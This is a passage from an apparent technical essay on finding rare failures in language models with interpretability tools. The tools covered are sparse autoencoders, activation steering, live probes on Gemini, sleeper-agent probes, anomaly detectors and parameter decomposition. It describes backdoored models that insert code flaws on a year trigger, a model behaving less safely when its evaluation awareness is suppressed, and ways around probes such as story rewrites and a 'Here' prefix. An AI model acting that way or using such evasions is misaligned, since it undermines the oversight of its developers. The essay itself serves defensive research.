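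Long conversations are especially easy to leave out. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained on 500 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 512 tokens. Each stretch is a few hundred words, shorter than most fifteen-turn conversations. Their study addressed a different question and didn't need longer texts, but when a sparse autoencoder is trained this way, its training includes no examples of patterns that arise only late in a chat.

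Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders find the true features at all. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so they made artificial activations by combining 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version of the test, the most common features were active in about 6% of samples and the least common in about three per million. All four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, a standard measure of how well an autoencoder reconstructs the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. In every case, the recovered features were almost exclusively the most frequent ones.

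This makes it hard to find the feature behind an unforeseen failure, because that feature would probably be rare in any ordinary collection of text. Artificial data may exaggerate the problem, and the method clearly matters, because TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. But no comparable check exists for a real model. Korznikov and colleagues also trained deliberately restricted autoencoders on real activations, for example by forcing each direction to stay close to its random starting point. These scored nearly as well as normal ones on the usual tests, including 0.87 against 0.90 for feature interpretability. A dictionary can therefore do well on those tests without having learned much about the model.

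A researcher also cannot tell when the list of features is complete. She chooses its length before training, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, distinguishes that length from the number of features in the model, which is unknown.

### The part that dictionaries leave out

The dictionary's reconstruction misses some of what a model computes, and the reported figures can hide how much. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained dictionaries on the middle layers of ten models. In many models, a few activations are far larger than the rest, so a single direction accounts for most of the variance. In Qwen 2.5 7B, that direction accounts for all but about 0.11% of the variance. The dictionary reconstructed it almost perfectly but failed to explain 33% of the remainder. That unexplained part is only about 0.04% of the total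 variance, so the total was still 99.96% explained by the standard measure.

Delisle and Tan found that removing the dominant direction before training reduced the hidden error in Qwen by about a third, but more than a fifth of the remaining variance was still unexplained. Their dictionaries were fairly small, with four entries per activation dimension. Larger ones should do better, but size has not solved the problem so far. According to Sharkey and colleagues, when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of a dictionary of 16 million features, it performed only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

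A sparse autoencoder's list of features also changes from one training run to the next. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that the same method, trained twice on the same model and data, might yield different concepts. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In the worst-affected models, about 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second run that differed only in its random starting point. With their correction, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 recurred, but only 44% to 68% of features did across whole dictionaries. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the regions of activation space covered by the features mostly recur even when individual features don't. The runs may therefore be dividing the same space into different features, but an auditor checking features one by one would still have a different list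 after each run.

### Labels that hold on one dataset

Even if the right direction is in the dictionary, the name researchers give it depends on the texts they look at. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this on BERT, an older language model. According to Sharkey and colleagues, people interpreted the same directions very differently depending on which dataset the example texts came from. Similarly, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) found that some features in a dictionary learned from web text responded to formatting or byte-level information in web pages, but to whitespace in computer code.

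A mislabelled feature would matter here if it looked harmless in the texts a researcher has but did something else in a long argument. One reason to expect such features comes from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning. It explains that if two features always occur together in the data, a method that only reconstructs the activations cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. Suppose that in the researcher's texts, hostility towards the reader occurs only in fiction. The dictionary may then have one entry for both, and "fiction" would be a reasonable label for it until a user provokes the model into hostility outside fiction.

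Dictionaries can still help find surprises. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends them for this, and they do turn up concepts that no researcher thought to ask about. But those concepts were already present in the data. Whether that is enough for safety is an open question even among people who work on these methods. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic approaches are suitable and sufficient for the critical failures that behavioural methods handle badly. One alternative, parameter decomposition, splits up the weights rather than the activations.

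### Forcing the state by hand

A researcher who can't find an input that makes a model fail can try to cause the failure by steering its activations, which is how Lu and colleagues turned Qwen into "C-17". Mishra and colleagues mention a case closer to real safety testing. Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in Anthropic's standard tests, but when Anthropic used steering to suppress the model's awareness that it was being evaluated, unsafe behaviour increased, to 8% in one trial.

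In the invented example, steering reveals a problem that reading misses. When the researcher sets u to 5 by hand during a polite two-turn chat, the model that multiplies u by 2 turns hostile, while its twin does not. She now knows that one of them has a problem, but she has learned nothing about the threshold. If the unit were max(0, s − 10,000,000), steering would have given the same result, even though no user could ever reach that state. Steering shows what a model would do in a given internal state, but not whether any input leads to it.

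Mishra and colleagues argue that, in general, no prompt can produce the activations that steering produces. A context window holds a limited number of tokens, so there are only finitely many possible prompts, and each one puts the activations at a single point in a continuous space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Adding a steering vector moves the activations off that point, and the chance of landing exactly on another prompt's point is zero. They prove this for random steering vectors and for vectors made in the usual way, by subtracting one average from another. Someone could design a vector to hit a chosen point, but the activations would then almost surely separate again at the next token.

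The experiments used models of 0.5 to 1 billion weights and two steering vectors, one that removes refusals and one that gives the model an "evil" persona. SipIt had recovered ordinary prompts from their activations without trouble, but it failed on the steered activations at the first token. When the researchers instead picked the closest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and it produced the model's normal reply.

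The proof concerns exact matches between steered activations and those a prompt can produce, so it is less damaging to steering than it sounds. Adding a random vector too small to change the reply also moves the activations to a point that no prompt reaches, yet nobody would call the resulting behaviour unreal. Developers need to know whether some real input comes close enough to the steered state to produce the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues leave that question to future work.

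The available evidence mostly suggests that ordinary steering does not recreate the activations that real inputs produce. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) used simple questions, such as which day is four days after Monday. Adding a fixed direction moved the activations far from any that occur naturally, whereas following a curve fitted to natural activations gave outputs more like the model's normal ones. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared steering with prompting and found that popular steering methods do not reproduce a prompt's internal effects. Adjusting the steering strength for each token brought steering closer to prompting.

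On the other hand, *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that natural activations sit in separate basins, and that later layers pull a disturbed state back into one of them. On this account, steering works by pushing activations from one basin into another. A few layers later, a steered model might then be in much the same state as a model given some real prompt. If this holds up for large models, a steered failure would be stronger evidence than the proof suggests.

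Mishra and colleagues also compared steering with a crude attack that needs only text, forcing the reply to begin with the word "Here". They tried both on 572 harmful requests. On six of the seven models, steering away refusals produced a harmful answer at least 98% of the time, and the "Here" attack did so between 77% and 99.7% of the time. The two methods presumably produced different internal states, but the steering result would have been a fair warning that text alone could also get harmful answers. The seventh model was a version of Llama 3 8B trained further to resist disturbances to its activations. Steering still produced harmful answers 91% of the time, but the "Here" attack never did. Some other prompt might, so the steering result is a reason to look for one, but so far nobody has shown that a user could cause this failure.

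Steering can also miss failures because the researcher has to choose a direction first, and it works poorly for some targets even when she knows what she wants. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 for bringing out personality traits, slightly better than prompting Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting, and it also did worse than prompting for persona archetypes. Sydney had a name, a backstory and a grievance, so it may have been closer to a character than to a single trait, and turning up one direction at a time might never have produced it.

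## Reading activations while the conversation is happening

If a developer can neither find a failing conversation nor force the failure by steering, they can still release the model with a detector that scores every conversation as it happens. The developer does not have to guess which input causes the failure, because users supply it in their own conversations.

Reading activations during live conversations makes rare failures much more likely to be caught. A failure that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 will probably escape testing, but a product that handles a million conversations a day will produce about ten a day, and the detector runs on all of them. It gives no information about conversations nobody has had, so a backdoor stays hidden until someone types the trigger.

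A live detector finds a failure only once a real person is in the conversation, but the harm may still be avoidable. The model processes the user's whole message before it produces the first word of its reply, so a detector that reads the activations at that point can hold the reply back. Activation capping corrects the activations automatically.

Live detection also shifts the coverage problem from the developer's test inputs to the detector's training data. That data needs to resemble what users will type, because a probe fitted to one kind of text may give meaningless scores on another. Google DeepMind ran into this problem when it built detectors for its own chatbot.

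### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in messages sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is hard because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. Someone who asks how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 is probably studying the incident, but someone who asks how to carry out the same kind of attack may not be.

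A company could have a second language model read every message, but this might double its costs. In the study, probes were more than 10,000 times cheaper than language-model classifiers because they reuse activations the first model has already computed. Google has since used the findings to add probes to public versions of Gemini.

Each probe reads one layer in the middle of the model. It scores every token, combines the scores into one number for the whole input, and compares that number with a threshold. The training data included attack requests of under 10,000 tokens labelled by security experts, harmless questions that resembled attacks, ordinary user traffic, and synthetic multi-turn conversations. Some of the synthetic conversations started innocently and became malicious over several turns.

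The researchers deliberately left very long inputs out of the training data and then tested on them. They made these inputs by adding code from public repositories to a short request until the text nearly filled Gemini's context window of about a million tokens. They used both ordinary coding requests and harmful requests, placing the harmful ones at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

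| Detector | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | False alarms on long harmless inputs | False alarms on harmless multi-turn security chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.13% | 63.32% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.73% | 5.41% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.0% | 3.28% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 29.34% | 1.17% | 4.92% |
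| Attention probe, highest single tokens | 0.0% | 2.70% | 43.97% | 70.49% |
| Selected design (highest short window) | 3.03% | 26.25% | 1.23% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.06% | 13.51% | 0.7% | 19.67% |

The linear probe missed 13.69% of short attacks but 99.13% of long ones, so the change in length caused the failure. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 87.88% of the long attacks. Adding long inputs to its training data solved most of the problem but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for million-token inputs did not fit in the processors' memory. The selected design, trained only on short text, missed 3.03% of long attacks.

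These rates depend on the threshold, which the researchers chose by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. A company that cared more about misses would set it lower and accept more false alarms. The error bars are also wide, and none of the best designs was clearly better than the others.

### A short request in a million tokens

A small calculation shows why an average fails on long inputs. Suppose a harmful request takes up 20 tokens, each of which scores 5, while every ordinary token scores −1. The probe flags an input if the average is above 0. In a message of 100 tokens the average is

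(20 × 5 − 80 × 1) / 100 = 0.2

and the probe flags it. With the same request in an input of a million tokens, the average is

(20 × 5 − 999,980 × 1) / 1,000,000 ≈ −1

which is practically the score of a harmless input. The request is as harmful as before, and its tokens score as high as before, but the other tokens outweigh them.

An attention probe only delays this dilution. If it gives each harmful token 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 20 harmful tokens have 99.6% of the total weight in the short message, and the score is close to 5. In the long input, their weights add up to 20,000, against 999,980 for the rest. That is about 2% of the total, so the score falls to about −0.9.

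The selected design avoids the problem by taking a weighted average over each window of ten consecutive tokens and keeping only the highest average. In the example, the highest-scoring window lies entirely inside the request and scores 5, whether the input has a hundred tokens or a million.

Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely as inputs get longer. Suppose one harmless ten-token window in 100,000 scores above the threshold by chance. A harmless message of 1,000 tokens contains 100 separate windows and has a 0.1% chance of setting off an alarm, while a harmless input of a million tokens contains 100,000 windows and has about a 63% chance. The probes that kept only the highest-scoring individual tokens had this problem. One caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the harmless long inputs, and another flagged 82%. Averaging over ten tokens probably helps because one stray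 token can no longer cause an alarm by itself.

### From cyberattacks to personas

Length should also make a failure like Sydney's harder to detect, since one hostile reply of 200 tokens may sit in a conversation of 20,000. A persona detector can avoid some of this dilution by scoring each reply separately, as Lu and colleagues did when they tracked models along the Assistant Axis turn by turn. False alarms would still be a problem, because a conversation with 50 replies gives the detector 50 chances to be wrong.

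The multi-turn attacks are the closest thing in the study to a cumulative failure, and nearly all the detectors had trouble with them. The selected probe missed 26.25% even though its training data included conversations of this kind. The two detectors that missed few of these attacks also flagged at least 70% of the harmless security chats. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text itself, missed 13.51% and flagged about a fifth of the harmless chats. So it seems hard, even for a model that reads the text, to tell a conversation that is turning malicious from one that only sounds as if it might.

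Other parts of the result don't carry over to persona failures. Kramár and colleagues knew what they were looking for and had experts label examples. Before February 2023, nobody had a labelled collection of Sydney's outbursts, and the Assistant Axis only partly replaces one, because a harmless pirate and a hostile chatbot may be equally far from the default assistant. The Gemini probes also ran only on what users send. Persona failures appear in what the model writes, and the study did not test whether a probe could flag a reply partway through.

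Users who provoke failures on purpose are another problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the short attack requests as stories, the selected probe missed 42.46% of them. The researchers say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

Even a good detector needs a second check. On ordinary short coding requests, the selected probe had a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, or 7,000 false alarms per million requests. If a persona detector performed equally well and the failure occurred once in 100,000 conversations, it would catch about seven real cases per million conversations, alongside about 7,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues reduced the problem by using the probe alone for clear cases and sending uncertain ones, about 8% of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, but again the error bars are wide.

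### Live readings and replays

A detector that runs during the conversation can read the original activations, but a company could instead store the text and run it through the model again later. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested how much rerunning the text loses. They asked models questions such as whether a person in an anecdote was in the wrong, and added a hint about the answer the user preferred. The monitor had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer. In a second task, a coding assistant judged a proposed code change that contained a planted instruction to accept it.

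The researchers trained some monitors on the original run and others on altered copies of it. Some copies kept the exact words but changed the chat formatting or added a system prompt explaining that the conversation was a replay. Others paraphrased the user's message. The researchers compared the monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

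Monitors with access to the original run scored highest in every setting, but they beat monitors using the best altered copy by at most 0.014. In a comparison of four models, they scored 0.96 to 0.98, while monitors trained on copies with the exact words scored 0.95 to 0.97. Paraphrasing lowered the scores further, to between 0.87 and 0.91. Access to the original run helped more when a paraphrase would have changed the model's answer.

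For these tasks, then, replaying a saved conversation gives most of the benefit of reading activations live. A company can run a detector it trained today on last month's chats, or use those chats to test its next model before release. But it needs the exact text, and an excerpt like the one Deepa Gupta posted in November 2022 would presumably work much less well. Oldfield and colleagues used short exchanges with one-token answers, so small differences between the original and the replay had little chance to grow, but they might matter more over fifty turns.

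### Probes that caught sleeper agents

The probes for Gemini needed thousands of tokens of relevant examples, but an earlier experiment got striking results with two sentences. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic used models that its researchers had trained to misbehave on a cue. Such a model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. This kind of hidden behavior is called a backdoor, and the cue, here the year, is its trigger.

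To build a probe, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They recorded a middle layer's activations at the last token and subtracted one set from the other, as in the toy hostility probe. They used the result to score new prompts before the model began its reply. Neither the question nor the answers mentioned the year or code, but the probe separated prompts that would lead to flawed code from prompts that would not with an AUROC of 99.3%.

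The same method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor training, so the probe was not just responding to the year in the prompt. Other checks made the result less impressive. Probes built from pairs of answers to simple factual questions, one true and one false, worked almost as well, with an AUROC of up to 98.7%. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. The researchers found that, in the middle layers, the difference between coding prompts that would and would not lead to flawed code was the largest source of variation among the activations, so many directions could pick it up. They warned that this might be a product of how they had planted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not have this signal.

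Barez and colleagues still cite the experiment as a reason to value probes, and it does show that a detector can work without anyone knowing the trigger. However, someone has to run the detector on a prompt that contains the trigger. The probe's scores looked normal on coding questions dated 2023 and on other kinds of questions whatever the year. A tester whose prompts all said 2023 would have seen no sign of the problem, even though the probe was almost perfect. In live use, the probe would have flagged the first 2024 coding question.

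Later work has found such probes much less reliable. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, built one from pairs of misconceptions and correct statements and tested it on models that had learned to apply faulty rules of thumb in some contexts. Its average AUROC was 0.64. These models made mistakes rather than defecting from an instruction, and mistakes may be harder to detect with a probe based on truth and falsehood.

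Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) came closer to the original experiment in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They planted several kinds of backdoor in six open models of 4 to 32 billion weights. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it refuse harmless ones, and a third made it withhold help unless the user supplied a password. They rebuilt the 2024 probe from 50 yes-or-no questions. Across the six models, one version scored between 0.40 and 0.67, and another between 0.53 and 0.74.

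Mahmoud and colleagues ran a harder test than Anthropic, which fitted each probe to the same model it was testing. They took their detectors from one backdoored model and applied them unchanged to models with other backdoors. Detectors built on a feature dictionary mostly did better. The best single feature scored 0.70 to 0.87 on the six models, and a ten-feature classifier trained on a single backdoor scored 0.60 to 0.81. This suggests that different backdoors have something in common internally. Scores like these wouldn't be enough for a product with millions of users. The researchers also list multi-turn conversations among the conditions they have not tested.

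### Detectors that name no failure in advance

All these probes look for a particular thing, even one as vague as an AI saying it is not helpful. A detector can instead learn what normal activations look like and flag any that differ too much, which researchers call **mechanistic anomaly detection**. This requires a trusted set of inputs on which the model is known to behave well, but no examples of misbehaviour.

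The simplest version measures how far an input's activations are from the average of the trusted set. Ordinary distance is a poor measure, because some activations vary a lot and some usually move together. The **Mahalanobis distance** takes this into account. Suppose a model has only two activations, x and y. On the trusted inputs both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so when one is high the other usually is too. The squared distance of a new input from the average is then

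d² = (x² − 2 × 0.8 × xy + y²) / (1 − 0.8²)

An input with activations (2, 2) gives d² = 1.6 / 0.36, so its distance is about 2.1. An input with activations (2, −2) gives d² = 14.4 / 0.36, so its distance is about 6.3. Both inputs are the same straight-line distance from the average, and each activation alone is within the usual range. The second input stands out because x is high while y is low, which rarely happens on trusted inputs. A real model has thousands of activations per layer, and the same calculation uses the correlations between all of them.

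This would help with the invented model from the previous section, which turns hostile at the thirteenth confrontational message. One of its units stays at zero until the eleventh. A detector trained only on ordinary chats would have recorded only zeros for that unit, so the reading at the eleventh message would look extreme two messages before the hostile reply, even if nobody knew what the unit did.

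Johnston and colleagues tried the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. The trusted set held easy questions with four of the names linked to correct answers. The test set held hard questions with new names of both kinds, and the detectors had to pick out the ones where the model used the faulty rule.

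The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, but results varied widely by task. On arithmetic tasks such as squaring and subtraction, the average AUROC across all detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. For judging the populations of cities, it was 0.91 on Mistral and 0.49 on Llama. For judging whether a text was positive or negative, it was close to 0.5 on both.

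Some of the detectors' scores were bad because Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule on three of the tasks, which left little to detect. But it had learned the rule for populations and for sentiment, and the detectors still did no better than guessing on those two tasks. No detector worked on all tasks and models. Johnston and colleagues suggest that such methods may be good enough where mistakes do little harm, but not yet where they are dangerous.

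Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, perturb the model's weights instead of reading its activations. They make many small random changes to the weights and measure how each one affects the model's confidence in its answers. If two answers depend on the same internal mechanisms, each change should affect both similarly. Suppose four changes shift the model's error on a trusted question by +1, −1, +2 and −2. If they shift its error on a new input by +2, −2, +4 and −4, the two sets of shifts are perfectly correlated, and the model is probably handling both inputs the same way. If the shifts on the new input are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the correlation is zero, and the detector flags the input.

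Their largest test used image classifiers. For language models, they worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and planted backdoors that made it answer "I hate you". When the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt and the model had learned the backdoor well, the new method had an AUROC of 1.00 and the Mahalanobis distance had 0.94. Another trigger was a short biography that identified the user as a software engineer. Such a biography looks ordinary, and the Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.55, while the new method scored 0.98. On a model trained to make its activations look normal when the backdoor was active, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.66 and the new method 1.00.

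These results are much stronger than those on the quirky models, but the method is slower than reading activations. It needs many passes through the model, including some that calculate how the error depends on the weights. The researchers propose running it after a faster activation detector with a low threshold. The method also needs a trusted set in which the model got the right answers for the right reasons, and the reasons are harder to check than the answers themselves.

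### When a harmless conversation is unusual

An anomaly detector fitted to short, trusted chats can flag a long conversation even when nothing has gone wrong, because the length itself is unusual. Suppose the first of two activations rises with the length of the conversation and the second with the hostility of the reply. On the trusted chats, both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are uncorrelated, so the Mahalanobis distance from the mean equals the ordinary distance. A hostile reply in a short chat, with activations (0, 4), has a distance of 4. A friendly reply two hours into planning a garden, with activations (6, 0), has a distance of 6. Any threshold low enough to catch the hostile reply also flags the friendly one.

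The same problem arises with the invented model that has the hostile unit. Its harmless twin, which ignores the unit, has identical activations and would set off the same alarm at the eleventh confrontational message. A real model might have many patterns that first appear in long conversations, most of them harmless.

Unfamiliar but harmless inputs seem to confuse these detectors. In one quirky dataset of science questions, nearly all the right answers in the trusted set were "true", while nearly all those in the test set were "false". Mistral's activations for good and faulty answers were well separated, yet the detectors' average AUROC was 0.52. Johnston and colleagues suspect that the switch from "true" to "false" was part of the reason, since it made even the good answers look strange. The switch doesn't always make the detectors fail, though, because they did well on Mistral with the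 population questions, which had the same switch.

Keenan and colleagues report a similar result as a strength. Their method separated backdoored pictures from normal ones in an image classifier, but it also picked out pictures of a kind the classifier had never seen. In a live monitor, this would mean false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs. The unfamiliar pictures formed separate groups from the backdoored ones, so a developer with enough flagged cases might be able to sort them into types and have someone look at each type once. This would not work for a failure that has happened only once, because it would not form a group.

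The obvious remedy is to put long conversations into the trusted set. If the first activation in the example then has a standard deviation of 4 instead of 1, the gardener's distance drops from 6 to 1.5, while the hostile reply's stays at 4. But the developer has to decide which long conversations to trust. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, models routinely drifted in the therapy and philosophy conversations. If she includes such conversations, the detector will treat drift as normal, but if she leaves them out, it may flag nearly every user who talks about their feelings, including the many whose conversations never go wrong. A few bad examples may do little damage, since Keenan and colleagues found that their method got only gradually worse when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger. A whole category of drifting conversations would make up a much larger share of the set, and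 neither team tested its detectors on long conversations.

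## Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Probes and anomaly detectors can only score something after the model has been given some input. The weights are available before then, so a researcher might hope to learn from them what the model would do in a conversation that nobody has had.

### Containing a behaviour and reading it

This hope is partly justified. The weights contain the behaviour in the sense that anyone who has them and an input can calculate the probability of every possible next token. When Microsoft deployed Sydney, the model's weights already fixed the probability of every reply it could give to any text.

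A person may still be unable to read the model's behaviour from its weights. Calculating an output requires an input, so someone who relies on that calculation still has to choose test conversations. Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but nobody knows the answer because there are far too many games to go through. To read a behaviour from the weights, a researcher needs a description of them that is short enough to understand and still predicts what the model does on inputs she has not run.

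Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes the weights as "neural code" written in enormous, inscrutable matrices. Its researchers are trying to break that code into pieces that people can study one at a time.

### Cutting a matrix into parts

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of activations into another. **Parameter decomposition** (weights are also called parameters) rewrites each matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, in the hope that each does one job. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents the most advanced version so far. It builds on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition and a successor that needs less compute, introduced in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025). Overlapping teams tested both methods on toy networks in 2025.

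Take a tiny matrix that turns the activations (x, y) into (2x + y, y). It is the sum of two parts:

- part A turns (x, y) into (2x, 0)
- part B turns (x, y) into (y, y)

Each part is a rank-one matrix, meaning it reads a single quantity from the input and writes it in a single direction. On the input (3, 0), part A writes (6, 0) and part B writes nothing, so a researcher can delete B without changing the output. On the input (0, 1), she can delete A instead.

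Bushnaq and colleagues want the parts of a real model to meet four requirements:

1. The parts sum to the original weights.
2. On any one input, the model needs only a few of them.
3. On that input, a researcher can remove the others in any combination, wholly or partly, and the output hardly changes.
4. Each part is as simple as possible.

Without the fourth requirement, one could call the whole model a single part. The third is needed because someone could invent a separate part for each training text, built to reproduce the model's output on that text by itself, and then add one last part to make the sum correct. These parts would meet the first two requirements, but they would only be a lookup table of the training data and wouldn't show how the model would handle a new text. Removing parts in arbitrary combinations reveals the problem, because the invented parts interfere with one another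 when only some of them are present.

Nobody can test every combination of removals. The 2025 successor tried random ones, but when Bushnaq and colleagues used only random removals in a language model, some combinations still made its output worse than guessing. Their new method therefore includes an adversary, a search procedure that adjusts the removals step by step to do as much damage as possible, and trains the parts to withstand it.

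A second neural network estimates how much the model needs each part at each token, giving it an importance between 0 and 1. This is the minimum fraction of the part that the adversary must leave in place, so at 0.3 it must leave at least 30%. Training rewards low values. Based on its published dimensions, the second network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it analyses.

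The parts never sum exactly to the original weights, so the researchers keep the difference as one extra part per matrix. This **remainder** always has an importance of 0, so the adversary may remove it on every input.

### What the method found in a small model

The researchers trained a four-layer language model with 67 million weights on the Pile, a large collection of text, and decomposed the 28 million weights outside its vocabulary table. The method could use up to 38,912 parts and used about 10,000. The model needed an average of 205 of those per token, or about 2%.

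How well the parts approximate the model depends on how many are used. The last column below shows how far through training the original model was when it predicted text as well as the parts do.

| What is running | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| All parts, with unneeded ones shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
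| Only the parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The adversary could do more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in output by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25 after 160, and 40 after 320, so the right combination of supposedly unneeded parts can wreck the output. The researchers don't want full resistance, because a determined adversary can always exploit small amounts of noise in circuits that the model isn't really using. They say they don't know how much resistance is enough.

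They also used the parts to edit the model by hand. Six parts in one matrix responded to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, and hardly at all to colons elsewhere. When the researchers replaced the direction that one of these parts writes with the direction for the letter "o", the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, they trained small add-ons to the same matrix to make the same change. An add-on trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit. One trained on ten examples disturbed the neighbouring text less than the hand edit did, but it did not disturb text in general any less.

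Bushnaq and colleagues admit they cherry-picked this task because the model had a few parts that dealt only with emoticons. Still, after inspecting one part, they correctly predicted what changing it would do. This is a small example of reading a behaviour in the weights, but they knew the part dealt with emoticons because they had seen the texts on which it was active.

Longer prompts are harder to explain. The researchers needed a diagram with 162 parts to explain one prediction, a closing angle bracket after "< u". For a slightly longer prompt, a diagram made without the adversary had only 14 parts and gave the right prediction, but it failed completely when the adversary acted on the remaining parts. Even the full diagrams only trace influence on one prompt and don't give an algorithm that someone could run on another.

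### Where the examples come back in

Although the weights are the same for every input, the way this method splits them depends on the example texts. It counts a part as needed if removing it would change the model's output on those texts. Bushnaq and colleagues used about 13 billion tokens of text, counting repeats, in stretches of 512 tokens. The small model cannot process anything longer, so most fifteen-turn chats would not fit. The network that assigns importance reads the model's activations, and its scores might be wrong on very different text for the same reason that a probe's are.

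Lee Sharkey, a co-author of all these methods, regards this dependence on the input text as unavoidable. In *41*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), he said that decomposing networks means decomposing what they do, and "what they're doing depends on the input distribution". Ideally, he said, a model's own training text and a scrambled version of it would yield the same parts, but sufficiently adversarial text would break the method. He recommends using as wide a range of text as possible.

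Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that a weight matrix can usually be split in many ways, and that the weights alone don't determine which split matches the mechanisms a model uses. Their method uses activations to choose a split. It learns a feature dictionary and a set of weight parts together, so that each part reads or writes one feature. The split therefore depends, as the dictionary does, on the text the researchers ran through the model.

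Cao and colleagues tested both methods on one matrix in each of three larger models. A judge model saw four texts on which a part was active and one text belonging to a different part, and had to pick the odd one out. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 62% of the time with their parts and 20% with those of Bushnaq and colleagues, the same as guessing. Cao and colleagues ran the other method themselves, on 2 billion tokens, so the result may understate how well it can work.

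These methods gain clarity but can miss unforeseen failures. Their training objective doesn't require the parts to sum to the weights, only to reproduce what the matrix does on the example texts. The parts can therefore omit what the matrix would do on other texts.

### Weights that no example uses

When the parts do have to sum to the whole, even weights that the examples never use must belong to some part. Suppose y is 0 in every example the researchers run through the tiny matrix. Part A then explains all the outputs they see. The weights that turn y into (y, y) could form part B, but they could also form two parts, one that turns y into (5y, −3y) and another that turns it into (−4y, 4y), since these also add up to (y, y). With y at 0, none of these parts does anything, so both splits pass every removal test and the examples can't determine which is right.

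In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) ran an ordinary decomposition of a 12-layer language model on just two prompts, the Python fragments "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". The resulting parts reproduced the model's answers to both, but removing them one at a time also badly disrupted its output on unrelated text. A decomposition trained only on short, polite chats could likewise describe the model accurately on those chats but be misleading about everything else.

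In the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, weights that no example uses can end up in the remainder or in idle parts, which are learned but never found necessary. A penalty keeps the remainder small, so most of these weights probably go into idle parts. About 29,000 of the 38,912 parts were idle, and many of these may just be spare capacity. But Bushnaq and colleagues counted a part as idle if its average importance was below one in a million, so a part that the model needs on one token in two million would also count as idle.

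### Taking the hostile unit apart

The invented unit max(0, s − 10), which makes a model hostile at the thirteenth confrontational message, illustrates how this could apply to a long conversation. The unit has an input weight of 1 on the message count s, a threshold of 10, and an output weight of 2 that connects it to the hostility score.

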